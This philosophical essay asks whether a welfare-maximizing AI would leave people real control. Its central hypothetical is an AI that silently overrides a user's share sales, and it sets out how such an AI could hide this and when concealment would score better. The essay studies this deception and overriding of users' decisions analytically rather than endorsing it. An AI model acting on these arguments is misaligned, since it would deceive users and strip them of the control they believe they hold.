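In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested how little control over an algorithm people need in order to accept it. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a math test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

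| Experiment | What people could do to the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 32% |
| First | Change 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |
| First | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second | Nothing | 47% |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

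People had real control here, because their adjustments changed the predictions that determined their pay, but an adjustment of 2 percentiles could hardly affect that pay. In the second experiment, the bonus fell by 10 cents for each additional 5 percentiles of average error. Moving every prediction by 2 percentiles could change the average error by at most 2 percentiles, and therefore the bonus by at most 10 cents. People found being able to adjust predictions by 2 percentiles almost as attractive as being able to adjust them by 10.

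In a third experiment, 818 people had to use the model for ten predictions. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied with the process, but their predictions were no more accurate. People who could adjust it as much as they liked did slightly worse than those who couldn't adjust it at all. The option to adjust improved accuracy in the first two experiments, but only because it led more people to use the model instead of their own less accurate predictions.

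Every adjustment had some effect, so we don't know whether a fake one would have pleased people as much. But if people are satisfied with such a small say, letting them have it does little harm, so there isn't much to gain by faking it.

Having some control may also have made people more willing to give it up. Before a second round of predictions, about 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. But the people who couldn't adjust it had made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how inaccurate their judgment was.

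### Agents that act for people

AI agents can carry out decisions as well as recommend them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of AI help: an "Advisor" that suggested trades, a "Coach" that commented on the player's own trade ideas, and a "Delegate" that bargained for the player. On every turn, players could ignore the AI and act alone.

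Forty-four percent of players liked the Advisor best, and only 19 percent liked the Delegate best. Yet groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the Delegate. The same AI model powered all three kinds of help, but players with the Advisor or Coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and made the kind of trades people make without AI. Unlike the small adjustments to the test predictions, these changes clearly made the result worse.

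The players may have been paying a control premium, but there are other explanations. The Delegate raised the earnings of players who weren't using it by 21.6 percent, while its benefit to those who did use it was less certain. A player who cared only about her own chips therefore had less reason to delegate than the group totals suggest. The totals also leave out any enjoyment players got from bargaining for themselves.

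Players may also have underrated the AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were more likely to hand over a decision if they thought the AI was accurate. But when they got new evidence about its accuracy, they adjusted their beliefs only about half as much as they should have.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* combined 106 experiments across a wider range of tasks. It found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but modestly worse than whichever of the two did best alone (a standardized difference of −0.23). The person was the better of the two in some comparisons, so this figure doesn't measure only how much people reduce the performance of a better AI.

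*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations. In their written answers, people were often willing to let AI do much of a task as long as they could oversee or approve the work, or make the final decision. Those who worried about losing personal fulfillment wanted less automation.

The students in Hosanagar and Ahn's Human Confirmation group had that kind of final approval and were still dissatisfied. People who imagine delegating a task may not foresee how it will feel, but the kind of task probably matters too. Ruth might be glad to approve a tax return that an AI had filled in, but feel differently about approving a birthday letter to her son.

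## Whether a false feeling of control can make a life go well

The students who could only approve or reject an AI's story knew how small their part was, and they minded. But under silent override, Ruth thinks she sold her shares when the system has kept them. Suppose she never finds out, and her income, health and moods are exactly what they would have been under effective choice. Whether the override has made her life worse then depends on what makes a life go well.

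### Ruth's shares and the theories of welfare

If hedonism is true, the override has not made Ruth's life worse, because she has had the same pleasures and pains as she would have had without it. A hedonist might still oppose it in practice, since Ruth could discover the truth and feel betrayed. That objection depends on the risk of discovery, so it weakens as the system gets better at hiding what it does.

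Desire theories give different answers depending on which desires count. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his 1984 book, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes his own life go better, so he turns to theories that count only desires about one's own life. The Success Theory counts all such desires, while Preference-Hedonism counts only those about things a person can detect by introspection.

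If Ruth strongly wants her decisions to take effect, silently overriding them harms her on the Success Theory. It doesn't harm her on Preference-Hedonism, because she believes they take effect. If she never cared whether her decisions took effect, as long as her money was safe, overriding them may not harm her on the Success Theory either.

Most desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, give the example of a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of liquid soap, thinking it is lemonade. Drinking it would not benefit him. The system could argue that Ruth's order to sell was a similar mistake, and that she would want to keep the shares if she understood the market. That may be true, but she may also want to run her own affairs, mistakes included, and learning more about the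 market would not necessarily change that.

On objective list theories, the override could harm Ruth even if she has no such desire. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy as possible items on the list. Ruth has lost some knowledge, since she is wrong about where her money is, and arguably some autonomy. She may take pride in how well she has managed her savings, but that achievement isn't hers. But pleasure is on the list too, so a list theorist could accept the override if it made her happy enough.

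In his argument for autonomy in *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill accepts that someone could be guided along a good path without choosing anything, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He also compares the ability to choose to a muscle, which grows only through use. This comparison is a stronger objection to open management than to silent override, because under silent override Ruth still studies her options and makes up her mind. But she can't learn from the results, because her choices didn't produce them.

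Mill's argument also fits awkwardly with his theory of welfare. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) interprets Mill as holding that only happiness is good in itself and that happiness is pleasure. If so, real choices can be better for Ruth than fake ones only if they lead to more pleasure for someone.

Joseph Raz didn't have this problem, because he was not a hedonist. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, which requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options and freedom from coercion and manipulation. One of his examples is a man who has fallen into a pit. He has enough food, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. Ruth seems to have far more options, but where her money is concerned she is worse off than the man in the pit, because his choices,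 though trivial, do take effect.

Raz thought autonomy was essential to wellbeing for people in societies organized around individual choice, so his argument applies to Ruth in Chicago but perhaps not to people in other kinds of societies.

### Sumner's authentic happiness

Sumner's own theory lies between hedonism and objective-list theories. He thinks welfare consists in authentic happiness, meaning that the person is informed about her life and judges it autonomously. The autonomy requirement is meant to exclude contentment that comes from conditioning or from learning to expect very little, as with the adaptive preferences described earlier.

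On Sumner's theory, Ruth's lack of information matters if learning the truth would change how she feels about her life. Her present satisfaction with her finances is not authentic if she would be furious to learn about the shares, but it may be if she would laugh and thank the system. Under open management she knows who is in charge, so if she is content with that, and nobody has worn her down, her contentment counts in full. Under hedonism, silent override could be better for her than open management, because it leaves her the pleasure of feeling in charge.

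Theories like this have to separate sound attitudes from flawed ones. According to *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, this is especially hard for a theory that also gives the individual the final word on how her life is going. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. Ruth's case shows why that might be a concern. Unless the autonomy requirement rules it out, a system that could make her the kind of person who laughs about the shares would remove the harm without giving her back any control.

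### The experience machine

The best-known argument that experience isn't all that matters comes from Robert Nozick. In his 1989 version, a machine can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved. They enter for life and forget that they entered. Friendly beings run the machine, and everyone else can enter one too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Nozick expected most people to refuse. The philosopher Roger Crisp, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), explains this by saying that people value doing things like writing a novel, not just believing they have done them.

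According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the experience machine argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in touch with reality, and the best explanation is that living this way is good for them. For decades, many philosophers thought the argument refuted hedonism.

Later experiments tested whether people respond this way and why. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's choice, asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Weijers (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013) and Hindriks and Douven (*Nozick’s experience machine*, 2018) offered people versions of Nozick's choice. Rowland (*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 2017) made life in the machine and life outside it equally happy.

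| Experiment | Choice | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine or stay out | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine or stay out (shorter text) | 71% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for life in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for life as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | A stranger's future, much more enjoyable in the machine | 45% |
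| Rowland | A stranger's future, equally happy either way | 90% |

Many people who refuse Nozick's offer are answering a different question from the one he asked. In Weijers's experiment, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the instructions, such as worrying that the machine might break. Others cited responsibilities to other people. Guido Löhr found similar mistakes among 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the laypeople who chose reality. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

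De Brigard's results suggest that many people also have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People don't want to enter the machine, but those who imagine already being inside often want to stay. The 13 percent figure exaggerates this bias because leaving meant going to prison, which hardly anyone wants. It also comes from only 24 people. The Monaco result is more informative. If people cared mainly about reality, most should have left for a pleasant real life, but only half did. However, leaving also meant giving up everyone they had ever known, which is a good reason to stay rather than a bias.

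De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk. It also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. Of the 77 participants, 55 percent thought the machine would be better for him. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 43 to 66 percent, so the result supports neither side.

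Weijers's notes also describe something close to a test of false control. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants read that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". In the later version, they read that it only "felt like" they did. This was the only change to this scenario. About 60 percent of participants (75 of 124) recommended the machine when the autonomy was real, compared with 55 percent when it was only a feeling. The difference could easily be chance, and the two groups answered a year apart. Still, if people thought a false feeling of control was disastrous for Boris, we would expect a bigger drop.

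### When the two lives feel the same

Boris's life in the machine is more fun, so someone who values both reality and pleasure might well send him back to it. Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose the real life. This version is closer to Ruth's case, in which her experiences are the same whether or not the system carries out her instructions.

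But people give up nothing by choosing reality in this comparison, so even those who barely value it will choose it. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure hedonism is true and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that being real adds 10 points to the value of a life. The real life is then worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points more on average, so she picks it. If everyone thought as she does, 100 percent would choose reality. *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) calls this the freebie problem in its criticism of a similar comparison by Eden Lin.

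Rowland also left out the answer that the two lives are equally good, which a hedonist would give. He replies that participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. These explanations are better evidence than the 90 percent figure, although people can't always tell why they prefer something.

When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. We can infer little about Ruth from this result, because the pill changes how people feel without distorting their view of the world, and silent override makes Ruth's beliefs false without changing how she feels.

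The experiments fit the view that contact with reality is good for people but that a large gain in pleasure can outweigh it. They also fit hedonism combined with some bias and a little doubt. The machine is a much more extreme case than Ruth's. Her friends and her choir are real, and only her influence over what the system manages is fake, so someone could think a life in the machine is a disaster and still think Ruth has lost very little.

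### A man whose family despises him

Other surveys ask people to judge someone else's life. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, described a cheerful, satisfied man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. As Bronsteen and colleagues summarize the results, participants rated his life before and after learning of the deception, and his feelings mattered much more to them than the facts he didn't know. The facts made more difference when participants judged whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" than when they judged whether he was "happy".

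*The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* reports a sharper result from an earlier survey by Haybron, in which participants judged a badly deluded man to be happy but said he lacked wellbeing.

Bronsteen and colleagues asked 1,128 people about characters who had one good thing and lacked another. On a seven-point scale, characters who were happy without having what they wanted scored 5.57 on average, and characters who had what they wanted but were unhappy scored 3.71. We can't be sure that the first group was happy to the same degree that the second had what they wanted, so the gap may partly reflect how the stories were written. Unlike Ruth, these characters knew what they lacked.

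Professional philosophers seem to disagree with the public. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 53 percent accepted an objective list theory of wellbeing, 19 percent accepted desire satisfaction and 13 percent accepted hedonism. Seventy-seven percent said they would not enter the experience machine.

### What a hedonist can reply

Perhaps the hedonist's best reply is that people dislike being deceived because deception usually hurts them. Someone who is wrong about where her money is will plan badly, and she tends to learn the truth when it does the most harm. People who have learned this may still dislike deception even when a philosopher tells them that nothing will go wrong, just as someone in a tall building may feel frightened on a glass floor she knows is safe.

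In 2000, Matthew Silverstein made the stronger claim that the desire for pleasure lies behind all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is hard to reconcile with the many people who knowingly turn down a more pleasant life. It is more plausible that reality appeals to us partly because being in touch with it usually benefits us.

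But explaining where a preference came from doesn't show that it is mistaken. People probably enjoy sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, and no hedonist concludes that the enjoyment is worthless. A hedonist who dismisses the preference for reality because it was useful in the past has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to the love of pleasure.

Hedonists can also point out that people's views on unfelt harm are inconsistent. Weijers reports that people answer confidently when asked whether an event they never experience, even indirectly, can make their life worse, but often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their back that never affects them. So we shouldn't put much weight on a quick reaction to Ruth's case, whichever way it goes.

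### Worse off or wronged

People who object to silent override may think that it makes Ruth's life go worse, or that the system has no right to deceive her even if she loses nothing. One objection can be right without the other. If a neighbor reads Ruth's diary, tells nobody and puts it back, he has wronged her, but it is much less clear that her life has gone any worse.

Examples of deception tend to mix judgments about how well a life goes for the person living it with moral judgments. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Readers feel that his life has gone badly, but they also feel angry at his family, and the anger may affect their judgment of his life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a similar worry about comparing a real life with one in a machine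 that feels identical. The real life helps other people, so it may seem better for the person living it when it is only morally better.

We can try to separate the complaints by removing the deceiver. Suppose a software fault that nobody intended or knows about keeps Ruth's money in shares while her statement shows a savings account. Her experiences and her real control are the same as under silent override. If she seems just as badly off, the objection was about her welfare. If most of the unease disappears, the objection was mainly about how the system treated her. The fault does seem less troubling than the deception, but not completely harmless, since she still isn't running her finances as she thinks she is.

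A pure welfare-maximizer would act only on the first complaint. Telling it that deception is wrong would not change what it does unless the wrong also made someone's life go worse, for example because Ruth strongly wants not to be deceived and fulfilling that desire is part of her welfare. The people who build or regulate such a system, however, can forbid it to deceive Ruth because deceiving her is wrong, without first proving that it harms her.

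### Why more data would not settle it

None of the evidence on control, from the shock experiments to the mortality studies, can show which theory of wellbeing is right. Ruth would rate her life just as highly under silent override as under effective choice. A hedonist would conclude that her life is going equally well in both cases, while a list theorist would conclude that she gave an honest answer based on false information. Both would have predicted the same rating, so it can't be used to decide between them, and neither can a brain scan or a death certificate.

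The surveys about Boris and the deceived man don't avoid this, because they measure what people believe about welfare. Most philosophers count such beliefs as evidence, but a majority can be wrong about what is good for a person.

Once someone has chosen a theory of wellbeing, psychologists could still help apply it. On the Success Theory, we need to know whether Ruth wants her decisions to take effect or only wants to feel that they do. On Sumner's theory, we need to know how she would react if she learned the truth. Researchers could ask people both questions before any system manages their affairs, because asking later could reveal a deception.

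## How much real control a welfare-maximizing AI would leave

A welfare-maximizing AI would have to decide what to do with Ruth's shares before philosophers agree on what welfare is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks a benevolent AI would let people run their own lives. His argument in *What I Think, If Not Why* is partly psychological, and he treats it as well known that "people are happier when they're steering their own lives".

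### The argument and its gaps

Written out in steps, the argument from psychology is short:

1. People's lives go better when they have control over them.
2. A welfare-maximizing AI does whatever makes people's lives go best.
3. Therefore, it leaves people in control.

The argument changes the meaning of "control" partway through. Most of the evidence for its first step concerns the sense of control, which people would also have if an AI silently overrode their choices, but its conclusion is about real control.

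Real control might be good for Ruth, but so are her health and her savings, and a welfare-maximizing AI will trade these off against each other. The argument therefore needs two more premises to show that leaving people real control is best for them. The first is that nothing short of real control gives people the same benefit. The second is that this benefit is larger than the harm people do themselves by making worse decisions than the AI would.

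The yoked experiments come closest to supporting the first of these. Unless researchers altered the rats' brains, only the rats that could actually stop the shocks were protected. But the researchers didn't try to make the other rats believe that turning their wheels stopped the shocks.

### A gift of $250

Yudkowsky saw the first gap himself. His essay *Free to Optimize* is part of a series on "fun theory", his name for the question of what would make life worth living if AI could provide almost anything. In it, he describes two ways help from a very capable AI could go wrong. People may stop making an effort because they expect the AI to rescue them, or the help may be so powerful that their choices no longer affect what happens.

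Since the first problem is about what people expect, he asks whether the AI could just lie, claiming that it won't help and then helping anyway when things get bad. He accepts that a superintelligence might get away with this, but objects that people care about more than their own state of mind: "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". This objection gives a reason not to lie, but it relies on a claim about what people value rather than a finding from psychology. A desire theorist could accept that claim, but a hedonist would not.

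He illustrates the second problem with an AI that wants someone to have at least $1 million. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives her $250. It would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing, even though $250 looks like almost no help. The table compares this AI with one that gives her $1 million whatever she does.

| What the AI does | Her total if she works | Her total if she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
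|---|---|---|---|
| Tops her up to $1 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives her $1 million regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The second AI gives her 4,000 times as much and leaves her far more real control. So an AI can take away someone's control without lying to her or overriding any of her decisions, just by adjusting its help to how well she is doing. A welfare-maximizing AI would tend to do this, since it would aim to help people most when they are doing badly.

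Yudkowsky's tentative solution is for the AI to give people a world with better rules and then leave them alone. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to use them for their own ends. He compares this with judges who follow precedent so that people can plan around the law. Ruth might get an income that stays the same whether her shares rise or fall. A commenter objected that rules that improve the world this much might be too complicated for people to predict.

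### Discovery and learning

Even an AI that cares only about how people feel has practical reasons not to fake control. One is that people might find out, which is more likely when they compare experiences. Ruth's son, for example, might find the shares while settling her estate and start to wonder about his own savings account.

Suppose an AI secretly overrides the choices of a million people, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of finding out in any given year. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody finds out is about 37 percent in the first year, but about 1 in 22,000 over ten years. One person's discovery might not expose the whole scheme, because others may not believe her. But to keep the secret, the AI would have to let them think she was confused, which would hurt her further.

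People also need accurate feedback on their choices to learn from them. A capable system could sometimes simulate this well. If it fakes a sale and shows Ruth the interest that the proceeds would have earned in a savings account, she learns what she would have learned from a real sale. But it can't fake how her body would have responded to a treatment. If it secretly gives her a better treatment than the one she chose, she will take her recovery as evidence that she is good at choosing treatments.

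The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that people will stop learning altogether. He told CNN (2023) that losing the incentive to learn would be "another form of catastrophe". In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years becoming competent, mostly because they had to. He thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

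Like Mill's comparison of choice to a muscle, this objection applies more to open management than to silent override. It also depends on learning remaining slow. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world where human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that AI could then do almost everything better than people, including enriching people's lives. Udell points out in *David Udell's Shortform* that AI in such a world could put knowledge straight into someone's head, and studying books to learn would be "just masochism". An AI with that ability wouldn't need to let Ruth make mistakes for her to learn.

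The philosopher John Danaher has a related concern about people's ability to act morally. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, he distinguishes moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who can benefit or suffer but don't take responsibility for shaping their own lives. He expects even friendly machines to make people more like patients. For example, an official who refuses someone welfare payments on an algorithm's advice, without understanding the reasons, is little more than a "rubber stamp".

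Danaher accepts that people who lose agency in one part of life may find more of it elsewhere. Someone who no longer has to drive or go to work could put the time into politics or friendships. But he is pessimistic because he sees AI taking over work, government and personal life at once. His main argument is that agency underlies the values of liberal societies, not that people would be unhappy without it. A welfare-maximizing AI would preserve agency for this reason only if agency were good for the people who have it, as the virtue ethics he cites implies.

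### An AI that is unsure what Ruth wants

Russell's own proposal gives an AI a different reason to leave people in charge. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what these are and learns about them from what people do. He reports a mathematical result that such a machine never expects to do worse by letting a person switch it off.

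Suppose, for example, that the system is considering moving Ruth's money into a new fund. It estimates a 60 percent chance that this would make her 10 points better off on a wellbeing scale and a 40 percent chance that it would make her 10 points worse off.

- If it just moves the money, she gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
- If it lets her refuse, and she knows what is good for her, she accepts the good move and stops the bad one. She gains 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.
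- If she judges correctly only half the time, she gains 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 point on average.

The system does better by asking Ruth than by ignoring her only if she is right more than 60 percent of the time. So this argument supports giving her a say only where she knows something the system doesn't. That is probably true of how she wants to spend her evenings, but not of which drug will lower her blood pressure.

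Uncertainty about what welfare is gives an AI even less reason to defer. Russell explains that uncertainty makes a machine defer only if more evidence could reduce it. Otherwise, the machine can average over the possibilities and act. Ruth's refusal is evidence about what she wants, but not about whether hedonism is true. An AI that is unsure which theory of welfare is right can therefore weight each theory by its estimated probability, and has no reason to wait for her answer.

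Russell's machine also differs from a pure welfare-maximizer because it serves preferences. If Ruth wants her decisions to take effect, that preference counts directly. But such a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, for instance by getting Ruth to stop caring who decides. Russell lists this as an unsolved problem.

### The case for faking it

The strongest reason to fake control is that people's mistakes can kill them. Danaher mentions that the head of Google's self-driving car project did not want steering wheels in the cars, because human drivers would be less safe. A welfare-maximizing AI could instead install a steering wheel that doesn't control the car.

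Suppose people's own medical decisions caused one more death a year per 1,000 people than the AI's decisions would. In a city of a million, leaving people real control over their medical care would result in 1,000 more deaths a year. The people who died would lose whatever control they had over everything else, and their families would suffer too.

The AI would also be much harder to catch than a human liar. It could keep the bank's records consistent with Ruth's statement, notice when she was about to check something, and obey her on the few occasions when faking the result would be too risky.

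### A simple model

We can put these considerations together for a choice between effective choice and silent override. Assume that both feel the same to Ruth unless she discovers the deception. Real control is then better if

pC + qL > M

- p is how likely the AI thinks it is that control matters for welfare beyond how it feels.
- C is how much real control is worth in that case.
- q is the chance that Ruth discovers the deception.
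- L is how much worse off she would be if she did.
- M is how much her own mistakes cost her, compared with the AI's decisions.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. C, L and M are in points of wellbeing.

| Case | p | C | q | L | M | pC + qL | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's savings | 0.3 | 10 | 0.05 | 40 | 4 | 5.0 | Real control |
| A more skillful deception | 0.3 | 10 | 0.01 | 40 | 4 | 3.4 | Silent override |
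| A perfect deception | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 4 | 3.0 | Silent override |
| A perfect deception, cheaper mistakes | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 2 | 3.0 | Real control |
| A dangerous medical decision | 0.3 | 10 | 0.05 | 40 | 30 | 5.0 | Silent override |

Ruth and the value of control are the same in the first two rows, and the answer depends entirely on how well the AI hides what it does.

When q is zero, pC is the only term favoring real control. With the numbers in the third row, the AI would leave the decision to Ruth only if it were more than 40 percent sure that control matters beyond the feeling of having it. No psychological experiment could raise its confidence to that level. If the AI is certain that hedonism is true, p is also zero, and it will fake every choice in which Ruth would do even slightly worse than the AI.

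A more capable AI is likely to have a smaller q, and often a larger M, because its decisions improve while Ruth's stay the same. Both changes favor silent override. But its advice would improve too, and if Ruth usually follows good advice, M could shrink almost to nothing, leaving the AI little to gain by deceiving her.

The model is also crude in treating the harm from mistakes as fixed, though Ruth may make fewer as she learns. And it adds up values from rival theories as if they used the same scale. Nobody knows how many points of pleasure equal the harm a desire theorist counts, so an AI could get almost any answer by choosing a different value for C.

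### Between the extremes

The AI has options besides obeying Ruth in everything and deceiving her. To compare more arrangements, we also need a value for feeling in control. We'll assume it is 3 points and keep the other numbers from the first row. The table shows what Ruth would lose under each arrangement, compared with an impossible ideal in which she makes every decision and makes it as well as the AI would.

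| Arrangement | Real control | Feeling of control | Discovery | Mistakes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Silent override | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Open management | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Revocable delegation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Real control within safe limits | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |

Silent override scores higher than open management here because it preserves a feeling of control worth 3 points, while the risk of discovery subtracts only 2. If the chance of discovery rose from 5 to 10 percent, that risk would subtract 4 points, and open management would score higher.

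The table's figures for revocable delegation are based on the assumption that Ruth loses a third of the feeling of control and takes back decisions that account for a quarter of the harm from her mistakes. For safe limits, the assumption is that the AI openly blocks the worst tenth of her decisions, which cause three quarters of the harm. Under these assumptions, both arrangements do better than the extremes.

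Revocable delegation and safe limits can also fail. Ruth will probably take a decision back when she disagrees with the system, which may be just when she is wrong. If she loses 3.5 points through the decisions she takes back, instead of 1, her total loss under revocable delegation is 4.5, and she would do better under effective choice. Safe limits block the decisions that look worst to the AI, such as refusing a treatment or giving her house away, but these may be the ones she cares about most. If blocking them takes away half the value of real control and half the value of feeling in control, her total loss rises to 4, no better than under effective choice.

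The power to take decisions back can also weaken without anyone removing it. After ten years of delegation, Ruth may no longer understand her finances well enough to manage them herself. She would keep more real control if she ran part of her affairs from time to time, even though she would make a few mistakes.

Someone also has to set the limits. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, argue that people are free only if they have adequate autonomy and no one dominates them. If the AI could tighten Ruth's limits at will, it might dominate her even if it never tightened them. Fixed limits that she could read in advance would leave her less exposed to its judgment and be closer to Yudkowsky's stable rules.

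Limits can also make people freer. In *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020), Danaher argues that government by algorithm can both free and enslave people. An algorithm can cut an overwhelming list of options to a manageable one, or take over decisions that a person would rather not think about. But it can also make people live within its constraints to avoid interference, which Danaher calls "micro-domination".

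If an AI limits people's control too tightly, the control they keep may not be worth having. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a fictional society in Iain Banks's novels. Its people are healthy, rich and mostly happy, and superintelligent Minds run almost everything. He thinks the Minds have replaced these people as the main characters in their own lives. Giving people small jobs that any Mind could do better, just to make their lives meaningful, would not solve this.

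The experiment on algorithm aversion points the other way, since people were satisfied with being able to adjust a prediction very slightly. But they were making ten predictions about strangers' test scores, and they might want more control over something like where they live.

### From nursing homes to superintelligence

Existing studies of nursing homes and workplaces may underestimate what people would lose if a very capable AI left them nothing to control, because human helpers leave some things unmanaged. Nursing home staff are busy and can't foresee everything a resident might do, so even a tightly managed resident usually controls something. Yudkowsky points out that we have little experience of care across a large gap in intelligence. The closest comparison is parents and children, and parents can't predict or steer a child in any detail.

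The same studies may also overestimate the loss. People in human institutions need control partly to protect themselves from neglect, and an AI that really cared only about their welfare would remove that need.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why this protection matters for society as a whole. They argue that governments and markets serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and military service. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, other states could end up in a similar position. People might still vote, but their votes would have less influence if politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them.

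They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence over where society is going, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get even basic necessities. Under open management, Ruth is relatively disempowered. If the AI's aim is really her welfare, it will keep her from absolute disempowerment, but she cannot ensure this once she has lost her influence over the AI.

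The people who build the AI therefore have a reason to preserve real control that the AI itself may not have. Suppose they think there is a 1 percent chance that its aims aren't what they seem, and that people who kept control would then avoid a loss of 500 points. That adds 0.01 × 500 = 5 points to the value of real control, enough to reverse the result for Ruth's savings even if the deception is perfect. An AI that was certain of its own good intentions would leave these points out. They also count only if people have control over the AI itself, such as the power to change its aims or switch it off, because Ruth's right to sell her shares would not protect her from the AI.

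Even this kind of control over each AI might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did as it was told, because companies and states that kept people involved would lose out to those that didn't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption seems questionable, since people who are losing their jobs and their influence might well interrupt the process, at least while governments still depend on them.

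A final difference is that a nursing home can't change its residents' nature, whereas Bostrom expects human nature to become fully malleable in a world with safe superintelligence. An AI could then remove people's need for control instead of meeting it, and it could no longer rely on findings about people today to decide how much control to leave. Yudkowsky would rather change people's surroundings before changing the people. But a pure welfare-maximizer would share that preference only if changing Ruth were worse for her, and she would probably deny that it was worse after being changed.
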